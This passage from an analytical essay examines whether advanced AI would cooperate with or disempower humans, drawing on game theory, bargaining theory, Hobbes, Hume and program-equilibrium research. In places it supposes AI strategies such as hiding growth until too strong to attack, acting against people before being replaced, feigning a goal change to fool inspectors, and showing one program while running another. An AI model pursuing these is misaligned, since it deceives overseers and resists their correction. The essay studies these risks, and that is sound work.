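The main evidence for what happens when a government doesn't need its citizens' taxes comes from rentier states, which live largely on outside income such as oil revenue. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people who pay no taxes take less part in politics, and the government can use its income to keep the army and the elite loyal. If AI systems produced most of a country's wealth, its government could live on taxes from them and would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

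The resource curse is the idea that resource wealth harms a country's politics or economy. Researchers dispute how much of the harm comes from the resources themselves, because countries with oil differ from other countries in many ways, and some had authoritarian governments before anyone found it. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall. But Norway still taxes its citizens and needs their work, so its example doesn't show what would happen if the government needed neither their taxes nor their work.

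Qatar, which Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil used as a hopeful example, supports both sides of the argument. Its citizens live well on gas money but have little say in how the country is run. Kulveit and colleagues call the corresponding outcome with AI "relative disempowerment", in which people may be richer than before but lose their influence over the economy and the state. In "absolute disempowerment", people can no longer meet their basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

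Even the harshest government has so far needed people to enforce its orders. Soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, and they have relatives in the population they control. A government with automated police and weapons would not face this limit. The danger may therefore be greater than in the oil states, whose rulers still depend on human soldiers and officials.

This offers an answer to Neyer, who asked how an AI could reduce people's power without a powerful state. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, no AI has to seek power, because companies and governments hand it over for their own reasons. A company that insists on human decisions may lose to a competitor that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind a rival country. A company that grows rich from automation can then spend money to change laws that would have slowed it down. If anything, a world government would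 make this easier to stop, because countries would no longer be competing.

The account is persuasive about the direction of these incentives but less so about how much influence people would lose. It predicts a permanent loss largely from historical comparisons, none of which involves a society that could run without people. Laws, elections and property might also last long after the need that helped create them has gone. Whether people could secure such guarantees while they still had bargaining power depends on whether the stronger side would keep a deal, which is a separate question.

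*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume technical progress continues without interruption while people lose power. If progress stopped when robots could do nine of the ten kinds of work an AI needs, the people who did the tenth would keep their leverage indefinitely.

But an interruption could also come at a bad moment for both sides. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in human skills as soon as automation looks likely, before the machines are ready. If young people stopped training as technicians because they expected robots to take the jobs, the supply of human repairs would shrink while AI systems still needed them. In Lo and Zhao's terms, h_A/h_H would rise because people had become worse at restoring AI, even though AI had not become better at restoring itself. The AI's incentive to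 help people would weaken as if it had become more independent, but the AI would still break down without them.

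## Whether agents with different goals would keep cooperating

Hobson thought Neyer was inconsistent to expect an AI both to help agents with "totally different utility functions" and to fear an exact copy of itself. But different goals need not be opposed. Two agents have opposed goals if every outcome that is better for one is worse for the other, as in chess. No agreement can then benefit both. Agents whose goals merely differ can be rivals over one thing and allies over another. The paperclip maker and the staple maker, for example, compete for steel but share an interest in their power station.

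*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024) turns this into a measure. It adapts a social science model of contention between people, and its misalignment score depends on which agents are present, which problem they face, and how far their preferences conflict, weighted by importance. By this measure, an AI and the people around it have no single degree of misalignment. They might score close to zero on keeping the electricity on and very high on deciding what to use it for.

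Hobson's phrase therefore doesn't settle the matter, but a better argument supports his view. Agents with unrelated final goals may still want the same means. Tarsney quotes the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who thinks that power is useful for achieving objectives almost by definition. If one agent can gain power only when another loses it, the two will compete even if neither objects to the other's final goals.

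### Two agents in a maze

*Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (Harris and Suo, 2022) tested this idea in a simulation. The work came from Gladstone AI, a company Harris co-founded. Two simple programs, one standing for a human and one for a powerful AI, move around a maze with 31 open squares. Each pair of positions gives the human and the AI separate random rewards, so one's rewards can't be used to predict the other's.

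The human first learns the best way to move for each of many sets of rewards, while the AI moves at random. Harris and Suo then freeze the human's behaviour and let the AI learn the best response to it. They chose this order because they expect powerful AI systems to learn much faster than people do.

Harris and Suo measure an agent's power at a given pair of positions by how well it can expect to do from there, averaged over all the rewards it might have had. A junction usually gives an agent more power than a dead end, because it is a good starting point for more goals. They then calculate the correlation between the two agents' power across all pairs of positions. A correlation of +1 would mean that the two agents' power always rises and falls together, and −1 would mean that one always falls as the other rises.

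| How far ahead the agents look | Agents can share a square | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (a reward one step later counts 10% as much) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (a reward one step later counts 99% as much) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, so agents with unrelated final goals tended to want opposite situations. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". In one comparison between short-sighted agents that could share a square, the human's power was 0.680 when the AI stood in a corridor and 0.653 when it stood at a junction. But the AI's power hardly depended on where the human stood, so it had almost nothing to gain from the human being in a bad position. The human lost power only as a side effect of the AI having more options.

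This changed when the agents were far-sighted and could block each other. The AI then had the most power where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. Signs of this appeared quite suddenly, once the agents valued a reward one step later at more than about 90% of an immediate one. For short-sighted agents, blocking had the opposite effect. Both lost power when they stood side by side, so they had a small shared interest in keeping apart, which made the correlation less negative.

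In an earlier experiment on a grid of nine squares, Harris and Suo also varied how similar the two agents' rewards were. Identical rewards gave a power correlation of +1, and unrelated rewards gave about −0.5. The power correlation reached zero only when the correlation between the rewards was about 0.2, so the agents' goals there had to overlap a little before the agents stopped competing. That figure depends heavily on how Harris and Suo mixed identical and unrelated rewards, so we can't use it to estimate how similar an AI's goals would have to be to ours to avoid competition.

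The maze leaves out most of what might make agents cooperate. The human can't respond to anything the AI has learned to do, so it can't bargain, retaliate or refuse to help. The AI can't break down and never needs the human. The experiments also build in some interference by tying each agent's rewards to both agents' positions, so whenever the AI moves, it changes what every square is worth to the human. Harris and Suo regard their results as examples showing that the effect can happen, and they released their software, POWERplay, so that others could try more cases. An obvious one would be a maze with a door that only the human can open.

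### When cheating pays

In the maze, looking further ahead gave the AI a reason to trap the human. When the other side can retaliate, looking ahead can make an agent more cooperative. Suppose an AI and its human suppliers have an agreement that brings each side 3 units a year. A side that cheats gets 5 units that year, but the agreement then breaks down and it gets only 1 unit in every later year. Let δ be the weight a side gives to next year compared with this year, so that a unit next year is worth δ now, a unit the year after is worth δ², and so on. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

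3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … ≥ 5 + δ + δ² + …

Cheating gains 2 units once and loses 2 units in every later year, so the agreement holds if

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

Two agents can keep cooperating without liking each other or sharing any final goals, as long as each cares enough about later years and expects that if it cheats, the other will stop cooperating.

The 1 in this calculation is what a side gets after the breakdown, and the two sides may get different amounts. If the stronger side gets W, its condition becomes δ ≥ 2/(5 − W).

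| What the AI gets each year after turning on its partner (W) | Smallest δ at which it keeps the agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 3 | None below 1 |

An AI that would stop running without its suppliers has a W of 0 and would keep the agreement even if it were fairly impatient. As it learns to maintain itself, W rises. At a W of 3, it does as well alone as with its partner, so cheating gains it 2 extra units and loses it nothing in later years. The agreement would then fail however patient the AI is.

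The prospect of replacement can end the agreement before W has risen that far. Suppose W is 2 and the AI weights next year at 0.95, well above the threshold of 0.67. If there is a 30% chance each year that the AI will stop needing people whatever it does, cheating risks its later gains from the agreement only in the years when it still needs people. The effective δ falls to 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665, just below the threshold. If both sides knew the exact year in which their dealings would end, the agreement could fail from the start. Neither would have a reason to keep it in the final year, so neither could use that year to reward good behaviour in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

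People can try to make the agreement worth more to the AI. With W at 3, raising the AI's share from 3 units to 4 brings its threshold back down to 0.5. If the extra unit comes out of the human share, people are left with 2, which is better than the 1 they would get after a breakdown. But they now have more reason to cheat, and need a δ of at least 0.75 to keep cooperating. If W rises further, the AI's share has to rise again to keep its threshold at 0.5.

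Cooperation isn't guaranteed even where the formula allows it. If each side expects the other to cheat from the start, cheating is the best response for each, so both keep cheating. An agreement may also be harsh on suppliers, since those with no alternative might accept very little.

### Hobbes's confederates and Hume's weaker creatures

Hobbes made a similar argument in *Leviathan* (1651). His character the Foole says that justice does not exist and that it can be reasonable for a man to break an agreement when doing so benefits him. Hobbes replied that nobody can hope to survive without allies. He argued that a man who says it is reasonable to deceive those who help him can enter a society only if its members misjudge him, and that he would be foolish to stake his safety on their mistakes.

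In Hobbes's reply, unlike in the two-sided game, the Foole risks losing every possible partner, not only the one he cheated. An AI that cheated a single chip maker might do nearly as well with another, so its W would be close to 3. If all its suppliers stopped dealing with it, its W might be 0. This threat protects suppliers only if they find out about the cheating and act together, even though some of them could make money by replacing the victim.

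But Hobbes was writing about people, whom he considered roughly equal. He observed that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or with help from others. An AI that ran in many places and repaired itself would not be vulnerable in this way and would not need allies. The Foole's argument is much stronger for such an AI than for the people Hobbes was writing about.

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they can't resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought the laws of humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but that we would not "lie under any restraint of justice with regard to them", and that they could own nothing without our permission. He thought justice exists because it is useful to those who practise it, and we would gain nothing by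 practising it towards these creatures.

If AI systems became strong enough, people would be the weaker creatures, and only the AI's humanity, in Hume's sense of kindness, would protect them. A machine that wants nothing except paperclips has no such kindness. Hume gave a real example of the danger when he wrote that Europeans' great superiority over Native Americans tempted them to imagine themselves as the stronger creatures in this sense, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity.

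Many philosophers reject Hume's conclusion because it seems to imply that we owe no justice to babies or to people with severe disabilities. That is a good objection if Hume is describing how the strong ought to behave, but it gives us no reason to expect that an AI without moral concerns would behave that way. A more useful reply is that Hume's condition is extreme, because his creatures can do no harm at all. An AI would still have something to lose by attacking people who could damage a few power stations. Fear could still keep the peace in a wide range of cases between equality and complete helplessness.

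### Promises that a growing power can't make

So far W has been fixed. If it rises over time, the weaker side can foresee this and may act before it happens. This is a commitment problem: a deal would benefit both sides but fails because one of them can't bind itself to keep it later. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon 1995) gives the best-known account of how such problems lead to war. Because war is destructive, under very broad conditions there is some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon asks why rational states sometimes fail to reach it.

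Suppose people and an AI have 100 units to divide this decade and another 100 next decade. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on, and the war costs each side 10 units. People would have an 80% chance of winning now but only a 20% chance next decade. If they fight now, they can expect

0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 units

and the AI can expect 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30. Both would do better to agree that people take 80 units in each decade and the AI takes 20, which gives people 160 and the AI 40.

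But next decade the AI could expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 units by fighting, so it would no longer accept 20 and would leave people at most 30. Even if the AI gave them all 100 units this decade, they would end up with at most 130, less than the 150 they expect from fighting now. So people attack, although both sides would have preferred the 80–20 split if the AI could have committed to it. Fearon stressed that a war like this happens because the growing side can't commit itself not to use its power later, and that the growth in power wouldn't cause the war on its own.

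The AI can foresee this reasoning too. It could hide its growth until it is too strong to attack, or it could deliberately stay dependent on people. Suppose it leaves them in control of enough power stations that their chance of winning next decade falls only to 60%. They can then expect at least 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 units next decade, and if the AI gives them everything this decade, they do as well as they would by fighting. The AI can get up to 50 units next decade, which is better than the 30 it would get from a war now. Its dependence would then make its promises believable. Neyer saw dependence mainly as a weakness that makes an AI careful, but it could also be worth keeping because other agents can see it. For this to work, people would have to be able to check that the AI was not secretly building its own power stations.

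An AI may also be the side whose power is declining. If it expects people to replace it next year with a newer model that has different goals, its best chance of getting what it wants may be now. People could promise to preserve it or to respect some of its aims, but nothing would force them to keep that promise once they had switched it off.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this bargaining model to AI systems with broadly human capabilities. He argues that commitment problems are especially likely between AI and humanity, partly because of such shifts in power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* makes a similar argument about states. If one country is about to build a superintelligence, its rivals are in the same position as the people in the example and might attack before it succeeds.

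### Other reasons why rational agents fight

Fearon's other main explanation is private information. Suppose an AI and people have 100 units to divide once, and a war would again cost each side 10. The AI knows whether it would win 20% or 60% of the time, but people don't. A weak AI would accept 10 units to avoid a war, and a strong one would demand 50. If people think there is a 75% chance that the AI is weak, offering 10 gives them a 75% chance of keeping 90 units and a 25% chance of a war, from which they can expect 30. That averages 75 units, whereas offering 50, which the AI would accept whether it is weak or strong, would leave them only 50. They therefore make the low offer and risk war, even though some peaceful split would be better for both sides than war whether the AI is weak or strong.

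A strong AI could avoid the war by proving its strength, and a weak one would want to pretend to be strong. But proof might endanger the AI by revealing a weak point that people could attack, or by showing them that it is growing quickly, which in the earlier example was their reason to fight at once. Goldstein thinks information failures are especially likely between AI and humanity, because people find it hard to measure an AI's abilities or interpret how it works, and because the two sides may analyse the same information differently.

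The Center on Long-Term Risk has tried to list every way rational agents could end up in a conflict that leaves them all worse off. The list, in Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, includes miscoordination as well as private information and commitment problems. For example, two sides might each commit to fighting unless they get at least 60 of the 100 units, because each thinks the other will probably settle for less. Each gamble could be reasonable, but together they lead to a war. Being good at making binding commitments doesn't prevent this, and may make it more likely.

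Some preferences can also make peace harder. A purely spiteful agent would want only to make another worse off, so no settlement would suit both. Clifton considers such extremes unlikely but thinks milder spite adds to the danger. If an agent counts each unit its opponent loses as half a unit gained, a war in which each side loses 10 units is a net loss of only 5 for the spiteful agent. Training could produce such preferences by accident, because an AI rewarded for outscoring its opponents can gain by lowering their scores as well as by raising its own.

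Clifton gives several reasons to doubt the hope that advanced AI systems will be much better than people at revealing information and making binding promises, for example by letting others inspect them. AI systems might become able to start a destructive conflict well before they can make trustworthy promises. Making themselves easier to inspect could take time and put them behind their rivals. A partial improvement could even do harm, since an agent whose threats are more believable may threaten more often. People face a further difficulty, because nobody can inspect a human government to check whether it intends to keep its word.

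### Law, property and rights for AI

People usually deal with commitment problems by relying on courts. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argued that a law that everyone accepts and that keeps the peace matters more in the long run than agreement on the right values. He compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to offer, so they mostly care whether the inhabitants respect their property. If the robots used the same law among themselves as with us, he thought, our savings could buy us a comfortable place in a very rich world.

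Hanson's readers asked why the robots wouldn't exterminate us. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he answered with a passage he had written in 1994. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, he wrote, but they know that the blond people might be next, and some of their best friends are tall. Many groups in a society could take over by force if they organised themselves, yet they rarely do.

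An AI can have a strong reason to respect the law if it fears that its own property could be seized next. Suppose each AI has 1,000 units of property and would gain 10 more from a general seizure of human property. If breaking the law against people raises the chance that others will later break it against this AI by 2 percentage points, the AI loses 20 units on average, which is more than it gains, so it has a reason to oppose the seizure. If the chance rises by only half a point, it loses 5 and has a reason to join in. The size of the risk depends on how easily the AI systems can treat people as an exception. The line between people and machines is much clearer than the line between short and tall people, and no machine has to worry about being classed as human. Retired people have an advantage that Hanson's comparison overlooks, because the workers who support them expect to grow old themselves.

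Hanson recognised part of this problem, noting that violence is more common between groups that live apart and have different cultures. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he recommended mixing people and robots, so that many natural alliances would include both, and using the same or similar institutions to keep the peace within and between the two groups. He also denied claiming that robots' values make no difference. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* considers whether creatures with less empathy could more easily organise a majority to ignore the law when dealing with a minority. It concludes that they could, slightly, because moral disgust deters some people from joining such campaigns, but that empathy explains little of why these campaigns are rare.

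One commenter objected that if we could build robots that value obeying the law, we could presumably give them other good values too. This is a fair point against treating law as an alternative to alignment. But Hanson's better argument doesn't require the robots to value the law for its own sake. They only need to find the law useful for dealing with one another, and find excluding people from it too troublesome or risky.

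In a 2024 paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose changing the law before AI systems become that powerful. They argue that by default, people and AI systems with conflicting goals are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. People could switch an AI off or change its goals at any time, so it has little to gain by being peaceful. Salib and Goldstein think that a right not to suffer needless harm would barely change this. They would instead give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. An AI could then gain more from years of trade than from a war.

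In the repeated game, these rights raise what an AI gets by cooperating. They also let the two sides do business in many small deals, which lowers the gain from cheating. With W at 2, the AI gives up 1 unit a year by ending the agreement. If it can cheat on only a tenth of a year's business before people stop dealing with it, it gains 0.2 units instead of 2, and the smallest δ at which it cooperates falls from 0.67 to

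0.2/(0.2 + 1) ≈ 0.17

This is a large improvement for an AI that still needs its partners. But if W is 3, the AI loses nothing later by cheating, and making the deals smaller doesn't help.

The proposal has two further problems. First, a court can hold an AI to a contract only while somebody can enforce the judgment, so legal rights work best while the AI is weaker than the state. Second, an AI that owns property can accumulate it, so in the example of the two decades, rights could make people's chance of winning fall faster, giving them more reason to fight early. Salib and Goldstein's rights seem most useful for keeping the peace between sides of similar strength. They might outlast that balance if AI systems came to rely on the same courts to settle disputes among themselves, as Hanson hoped.

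### Agents without one overriding goal

The arguments so far assume that each side tries to get as much as it can of one thing. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2025 that instrumental goals are friendlier than final goals. In their example, a cook whose only final goal is to bake a chocolate cake doesn't care if the oven melts once the cake is done. But while she is out getting cocoa powder, she does care about the oven, because she still has to use it. Her instrumental goal is implicitly to get cocoa without ruining anything else the cake requires. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that we might build an AI that has only instrumental goals and tries not to obstruct convergent instrumental goals, which many agents share.

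Such an AI would have something like Neyer's caution built into it, even if it depended on nobody. However, the cook's example shows only that she protects her own oven. If her neighbour's oven is no use to her, fetching cocoa gives her no reason to spare it. Agents also fight over convergent goals because they share them, as the two agents in the maze did over junctions. Wentworth and Lorell's idea is therefore more promising as a proposal for what to build than as a prediction of how an arbitrary AI would behave.

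In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) questions whether real agents have a single overriding goal. Evolution has given animals many separate mechanisms for telling good from bad, such as pain, taste, thirst and fear, and people also have social norms and long-term plans. Each mechanism evaluates a different aspect of a situation, and the animal never combines the results into one number. Heylighen follows the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who thought that achieving a goal in the real world means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits.

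An agent like this might be easier to cooperate with than one that always wants more. If 3 units a year keep everything it cares about within limits, getting 5 by cheating is no better, so it has no reason to cheat even if W is 3. But having many values doesn't make an agent peaceful. Heylighen points out that competition for resources has also given animals a drive for dominance, which he blames for wars, coups and poisonings among people.

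Heylighen argues that AI systems lack this drive because they did not evolve by competing to survive. People select them for being useful, which if anything makes them submissive. They also do nothing to maintain themselves, and he writes that an AI would simply stop if its electricity failed. If he is right, Hobson's fears are misplaced. Neyer's hopes are too, because an AI that doesn't care whether it keeps running has no reason to support the people who run it.

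Heylighen's description fits a chatbot answering a question better than an AI with a long task to finish. The o1-preview model restarted a broken program in its security test because it needed the program for its task, and it didn't need a drive to survive to do that. Heylighen also argues that no physical computer could work out a realistic utility function, because it would have to consider far too many possible outcomes, and that this rules out convergent instrumental goals. That is a good reason to doubt that any AI will be a perfect maximizer, but an agent can notice that it needs electricity to finish its work without evaluating every possible future.

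Heylighen's point about selection is stronger, at least while people decide which AI systems to keep. If AI systems designed and chose their own successors, usefulness to people would no longer determine which ones spread, and selection might favour the competitive traits he finds in animals.

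## Would AI systems cooperate with their copies and with each other?

An exact copy should be the easiest partner for an AI to cooperate with, since both start with the same goals. Hobson therefore thought it absurd that Neyer's AI would help people with unrelated goals but be too afraid to copy itself.

### Why a copy might be dangerous

Neyer compared starting a copy in a distant data centre to a cell dividing. Hardware fails at random, and a fault could change the copy's goal or its judgement. The original could build a kill switch into the copy, but that helps only if the original stays undamaged. In his hardest case, an AI runs in two data centres, and each instance concludes that the other is damaged. He asked how the two could settle the disagreement.

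Aaro Salosensaari added that copies would diverge even if nothing broke. They are useful because they work in different places, so they receive different inputs and end up in states that nobody predicted. One copy might change its goal and pretend to cooperate in order to take the other's resources. He suggested that an AI might prefer to create a limited program that could prove its goal was still compatible and would shut down when its task was done. But he pointed out that building such a program is much like the problem people face in making AI safe, and that we shouldn't assume an AI would find it easy.

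Some goals make even undamaged copies of an AI rivals. If an AI wants the number in its own memory unit to be as high as possible, its copy wants a high number in a different memory unit, so the two have no final goal in common even though their code is identical. By contrast, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in the universe shares that goal with its copy, and neither cares which of them makes the paperclips.

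Hobson proposed two remedies for the case of the two data centres: a majority vote among three AIs, or a cryptographic consensus protocol, a set of rules that lets computers agree even if some are faulty. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy has a 5% chance of being damaged in a given year, independently of the others. With two copies, there is a 9.5% chance that exactly one is damaged, which would make a vote between them a tie. With three, the vote can go wrong only if at least two are damaged, which has about a 0.7% chance of happening. A damaged copy might send the others conflicting messages, but if every message carries a digital signature, they can compare messages and detect the conflict.

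These remedies work well against random faults but much less well against faults that the copies share. If a bad software update has a 2% chance of damaging all three copies, voting can't reduce the risk below 2%. If the copies have drifted towards three different goals, there is no majority version to restore. The copies also need a way to switch off whichever one loses the vote, and two damaged copies could use it against a healthy one.

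Ngo's defence of copying required only that an AI could trust its copies far more than it could trust anyone else. He could easily imagine being nice to copies of himself while defecting against the rest of the world. He is probably right about trust, but an AI also needs partners who can do things it can't do itself, such as replace a processor, which a copy in another data centre can't do either.

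### Whether Neyer contradicted himself

An agent can be both useful and dangerous, so we have to measure both in the same units. Suppose technicians bring an AI 600 units of benefit a year, with a 20% chance of doing it 1,000 units of damage. On average, they are worth 400 units. A copy would bring extra computing worth 80 units. The AI puts the chance that the copy would cause trouble at only 2%, but the copy would have all the AI's own abilities and could do 5,000 units of damage. On average, it would be worth −20 units. The AI should therefore support the technicians and not make the copy. If the chance of trouble were 1%, the copy would be worth 30 units and the AI should make it.

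The technicians also already exist, so an AI that turns on them loses their work and may have to fight them. If it decides not to make a copy, it only gives up what the copy would have contributed.

Hobson also overstated Neyer's position. Neyer said that copying itself might be a huge risk for an AI unless it was sure to draw the boundary around its dependencies too wide rather than too narrow. He did not say that an AI would never copy itself, and he even argued that an AI that can die needs other agents who share its goals to carry on its work.

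So the charge of contradiction fails, but it exposes a gap in Neyer's argument. He mostly counted the benefits people provide and the risks copies pose, and he never compared the two. His remark that other agents bring risks just by being present applies to people too. The comparison also changes once robots can do repairs. If the technicians' contribution falls from 600 units to 50 and they remain as dangerous as before, their net value is −150 units, and the AI would prefer the copy.

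### Programs that read each other's code

Software may be able to cooperate in ways that people can't. In a repeated game, each side can keep an agreement because cheating would end it. Programs that can read each other's source code can sometimes cooperate even if they play only once.

Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 units if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Two ordinary agents who meet once will both cheat. But the outcome can change if each side submits a program to play for it, and each program reads the other's code before choosing. CliqueBot is a program that cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Against CliqueBot, a player who also submits CliqueBot gets 3, and one who submits anything else gets at most 1. If both submit CliqueBot, neither can gain by switching,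 so the pair is an equilibrium. Tennenholtz analysed such cases in 2004 under the name "program equilibrium", although others had described the same program before him.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that cooperating only with exact copies is brittle. Two CliqueBots that differ in some trivial detail would defect against each other, and a world full of such programs would resemble "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A program could instead simulate its opponent to predict its move, but if the opponent is also simulating it, neither simulation finishes.

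Barasz and colleagues therefore study FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove from the standard axioms of arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. (Logicians can encode programs as numbers, so a statement about what a program does becomes a statement about arithmetic.) Suppose two FairBots, X and Y, meet. A result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that they both cooperate, although each needs a proof about the other and it might seem that they could just as well both cheat. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S itself.

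1. X will cooperate if there is a proof that Y cooperates, because that is how X works. In the same way, Y will cooperate if there is a proof that X cooperates.
2. Let S be the statement "X and Y both cooperate". If S is provable, then each program can find the proof it needs, and both cooperate. So if S is provable, S is true.
3. Step 2 follows from the code of the two programs, so the formal system can prove it.
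4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove S. X and Y find the proofs they need, and both cooperate.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives a shorter version for a FairBot that meets its exact copy, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that researchers have since checked this kind of cooperation by machine. But the two FairBots don't have to be copies. They can be written in different programming languages and search for proofs in different formal systems. Neither FairBot needs to know the other's goals, so the method could work between agents whose goals are unrelated.

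If the axioms of arithmetic prove nothing false, FairBot never cooperates with a program that cheats it. However, it does cooperate with a program that cooperates with everybody, even though it could get 5 units by cheating. Barasz and colleagues prefer a program called PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would cheat a program that always cheats.

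| Program | Units against its exact copy | Against a FairBot | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

PrudentBot would cheat a supplier who helps unconditionally. A technician who would keep repairing the AI however badly it treated him is in the same position as the program that always cooperates. PrudentBot would cooperate with him only if it could prove that he would stop work if it treated him badly.

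### Obstacles to verification

These results assume that finding a proof is practical. A FairBot that can search only very short proofs finds none and cheats. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves that two FairBots with a limit on proof length cooperate if the limit is high enough, but its example of an extremely large limit is 10¹⁰⁰. Barasz and colleagues concede that such programs are often very inefficient. Today's AI systems are also much harder to reason about than FairBot. A language model's behavior depends on billions of numbers set in training, and nobody knows how to prove from those numbers that it will keep a bargain.

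A program also needs a way to verify that the code it reads is the code its partner will run. An AI could show its partner one program and run another. To rule this out, the partner would need access to the machine or an inspector it trusted. While people still run the data centres, they might be the only inspectors available.

An AI may also have good reason to keep its workings private. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave the castle alone if they know it is strong, destroy it if they know it is weak, and only raid the fields if they don't know. An AI that can lie can't convince anybody that its castle is strong, so the attackers always raid the fields. An AI that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever it is, so attackers can infer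 from its silence that the castle is weak, and it loses the castle half the time. If losing the castle is a loss of 100 and a raid is a loss of 20, the AI that can't lie loses 50 on average and the AI that can lie loses 20. Miller and colleagues suggest that AI systems might agree to a program that inspects their code and reveals only their utility functions, which would keep their other secrets private.

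### Merging two goals

FairBot can establish that both sides will cooperate, but not how they should divide the gains. Two AI systems could settle the division by adopting the same utility function. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance, and each changes its utility function to give half the weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks.

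To see what they might gain, suppose there are two factories. The northern one can make 60 million paperclips or 20 million thumbtacks, and the southern one can make 20 million paperclips or 60 million thumbtacks. If the two AI systems fight, each has an even chance of winning both factories, but the fighting destroys a quarter of their output. The winner would make 60 million of its own product and the loser none, so each can expect 30 million. If both instead maximize

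½ × paperclips + ½ × thumbtacks

the northern factory makes paperclips, the southern one makes thumbtacks, and there are 60 million of each. Each AI gets twice what it could expect from a fight, judged by its original goal. Neither has a reason to betray the other if it later becomes stronger, because both now want the same thing. In this way a merger could solve the commitment problem that makes a growing power hard to trust.

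But equal weights can give very unequal results. Suppose better machinery allows the northern factory to make 70 million thumbtacks instead of 20 million. The merged goal now favours thumbtacks in both factories, so nobody makes any paperclips. The paperclip maker could have prevented this by insisting on a weight of 0.6 for paperclips and 0.4 for thumbtacks, which would have kept the northern factory on paperclips (0.6 × 60 = 36, against 0.4 × 70 = 28). So the two still have to bargain over the weights, and they have to foresee which inventions might change what those weights lead to.

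### Changing a goal to win trust

Bostrom listed keeping one's final goals unchanged as a convergent instrumental goal, but Miller and colleagues give three conditions under which an AI might change them. The AI must expect the change to leave it better off, judged by its old goal, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe at least part of its utility function.

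Adopting a new goal can achieve more for an AI than keeping its old goal and behaving as if it had the new one, because others may be responding to the goal as well as to the behaviour. Suppose the AI promises to reward Alice if she helps it. Once she has helped, it gains nothing by rewarding her. She can foresee this, so she doesn't help. If the AI visibly changes itself so that it would hate to break such a promise, she can rely on the promise.

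Pretending to change its goal would be even better for the AI, if it worked. Suppose a paperclip maker gets 500 units, measured by its original goal, if it really changes. It gets 1,000 if it successfully pretends, and nothing if people catch it and switch it off. It does better to pretend if its chance of success is more than 50%. That chance probably rises as an AI becomes more capable than its inspectors, so a change of goal is easiest to trust in an AI that isn't capable of fooling them.

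An AI might also sincerely change its goal but first hide a program that will later restore the old one. Once changed, it wouldn't want the old goal back, so it would search for anything its earlier self had hidden. The change is less valuable because this search uses resources and because the AI's partners would know it might fail. The ability to change its goal can even weaken an AI's ordinary reasons for honesty. An AI that breaks a promise could win back trust by altering itself, so it has less to lose from a bad reputation.

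Agreeing to change its goal can also be dangerous for the AI. Miller and colleagues extend their example of the paperclip maker and the thumbtack maker with a third AI, which loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless the two allies adopt its goal. They agree, because peace would bring so many more thumbtacks than war that their merged goal favours it even with no paperclips. The former paperclip maker now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although each of the two changes it agreed to made sense by the goal it had at the time. It could have protected itself by committing in advance to refuse any change that would be worse by its original goal.

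### Whether people would be left out

People can't do most of this. A brain has no source code that FairBot could read, so FairBot would find no proof that a person will cooperate, and it would refuse to cooperate even if the person was going to. People also can't rewrite their own goals and show that they have done so. AI systems might therefore make agreements with each other that people could not join, including agreements about how to divide what people own.

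People might get round this by letting software act for them. A company could let a simple program control its power station and supply electricity as long as the AI keeps its side of a bargain. The AI could read the program, but that would reassure it only if the company couldn't override the program, so people would have to give up some control to be trusted.

Miller and colleagues begin their paper with a story in which changing a goal does protect people. A paperclip maker fears that its programmers will switch it off, so it gives half the weight in its utility function to what they want. Later it gives a third each to paperclips, its programmers' welfare and the flourishing of humanity. By the time it is powerful enough to turn everybody into paperclips, it no longer wants to. This protection could last after the AI stopped depending on people, whereas support for suppliers probably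 would not. But people would have to secure it, and be able to check it, while the AI still had to care what they thought. Miller and colleagues expect that an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent would not change its goal.

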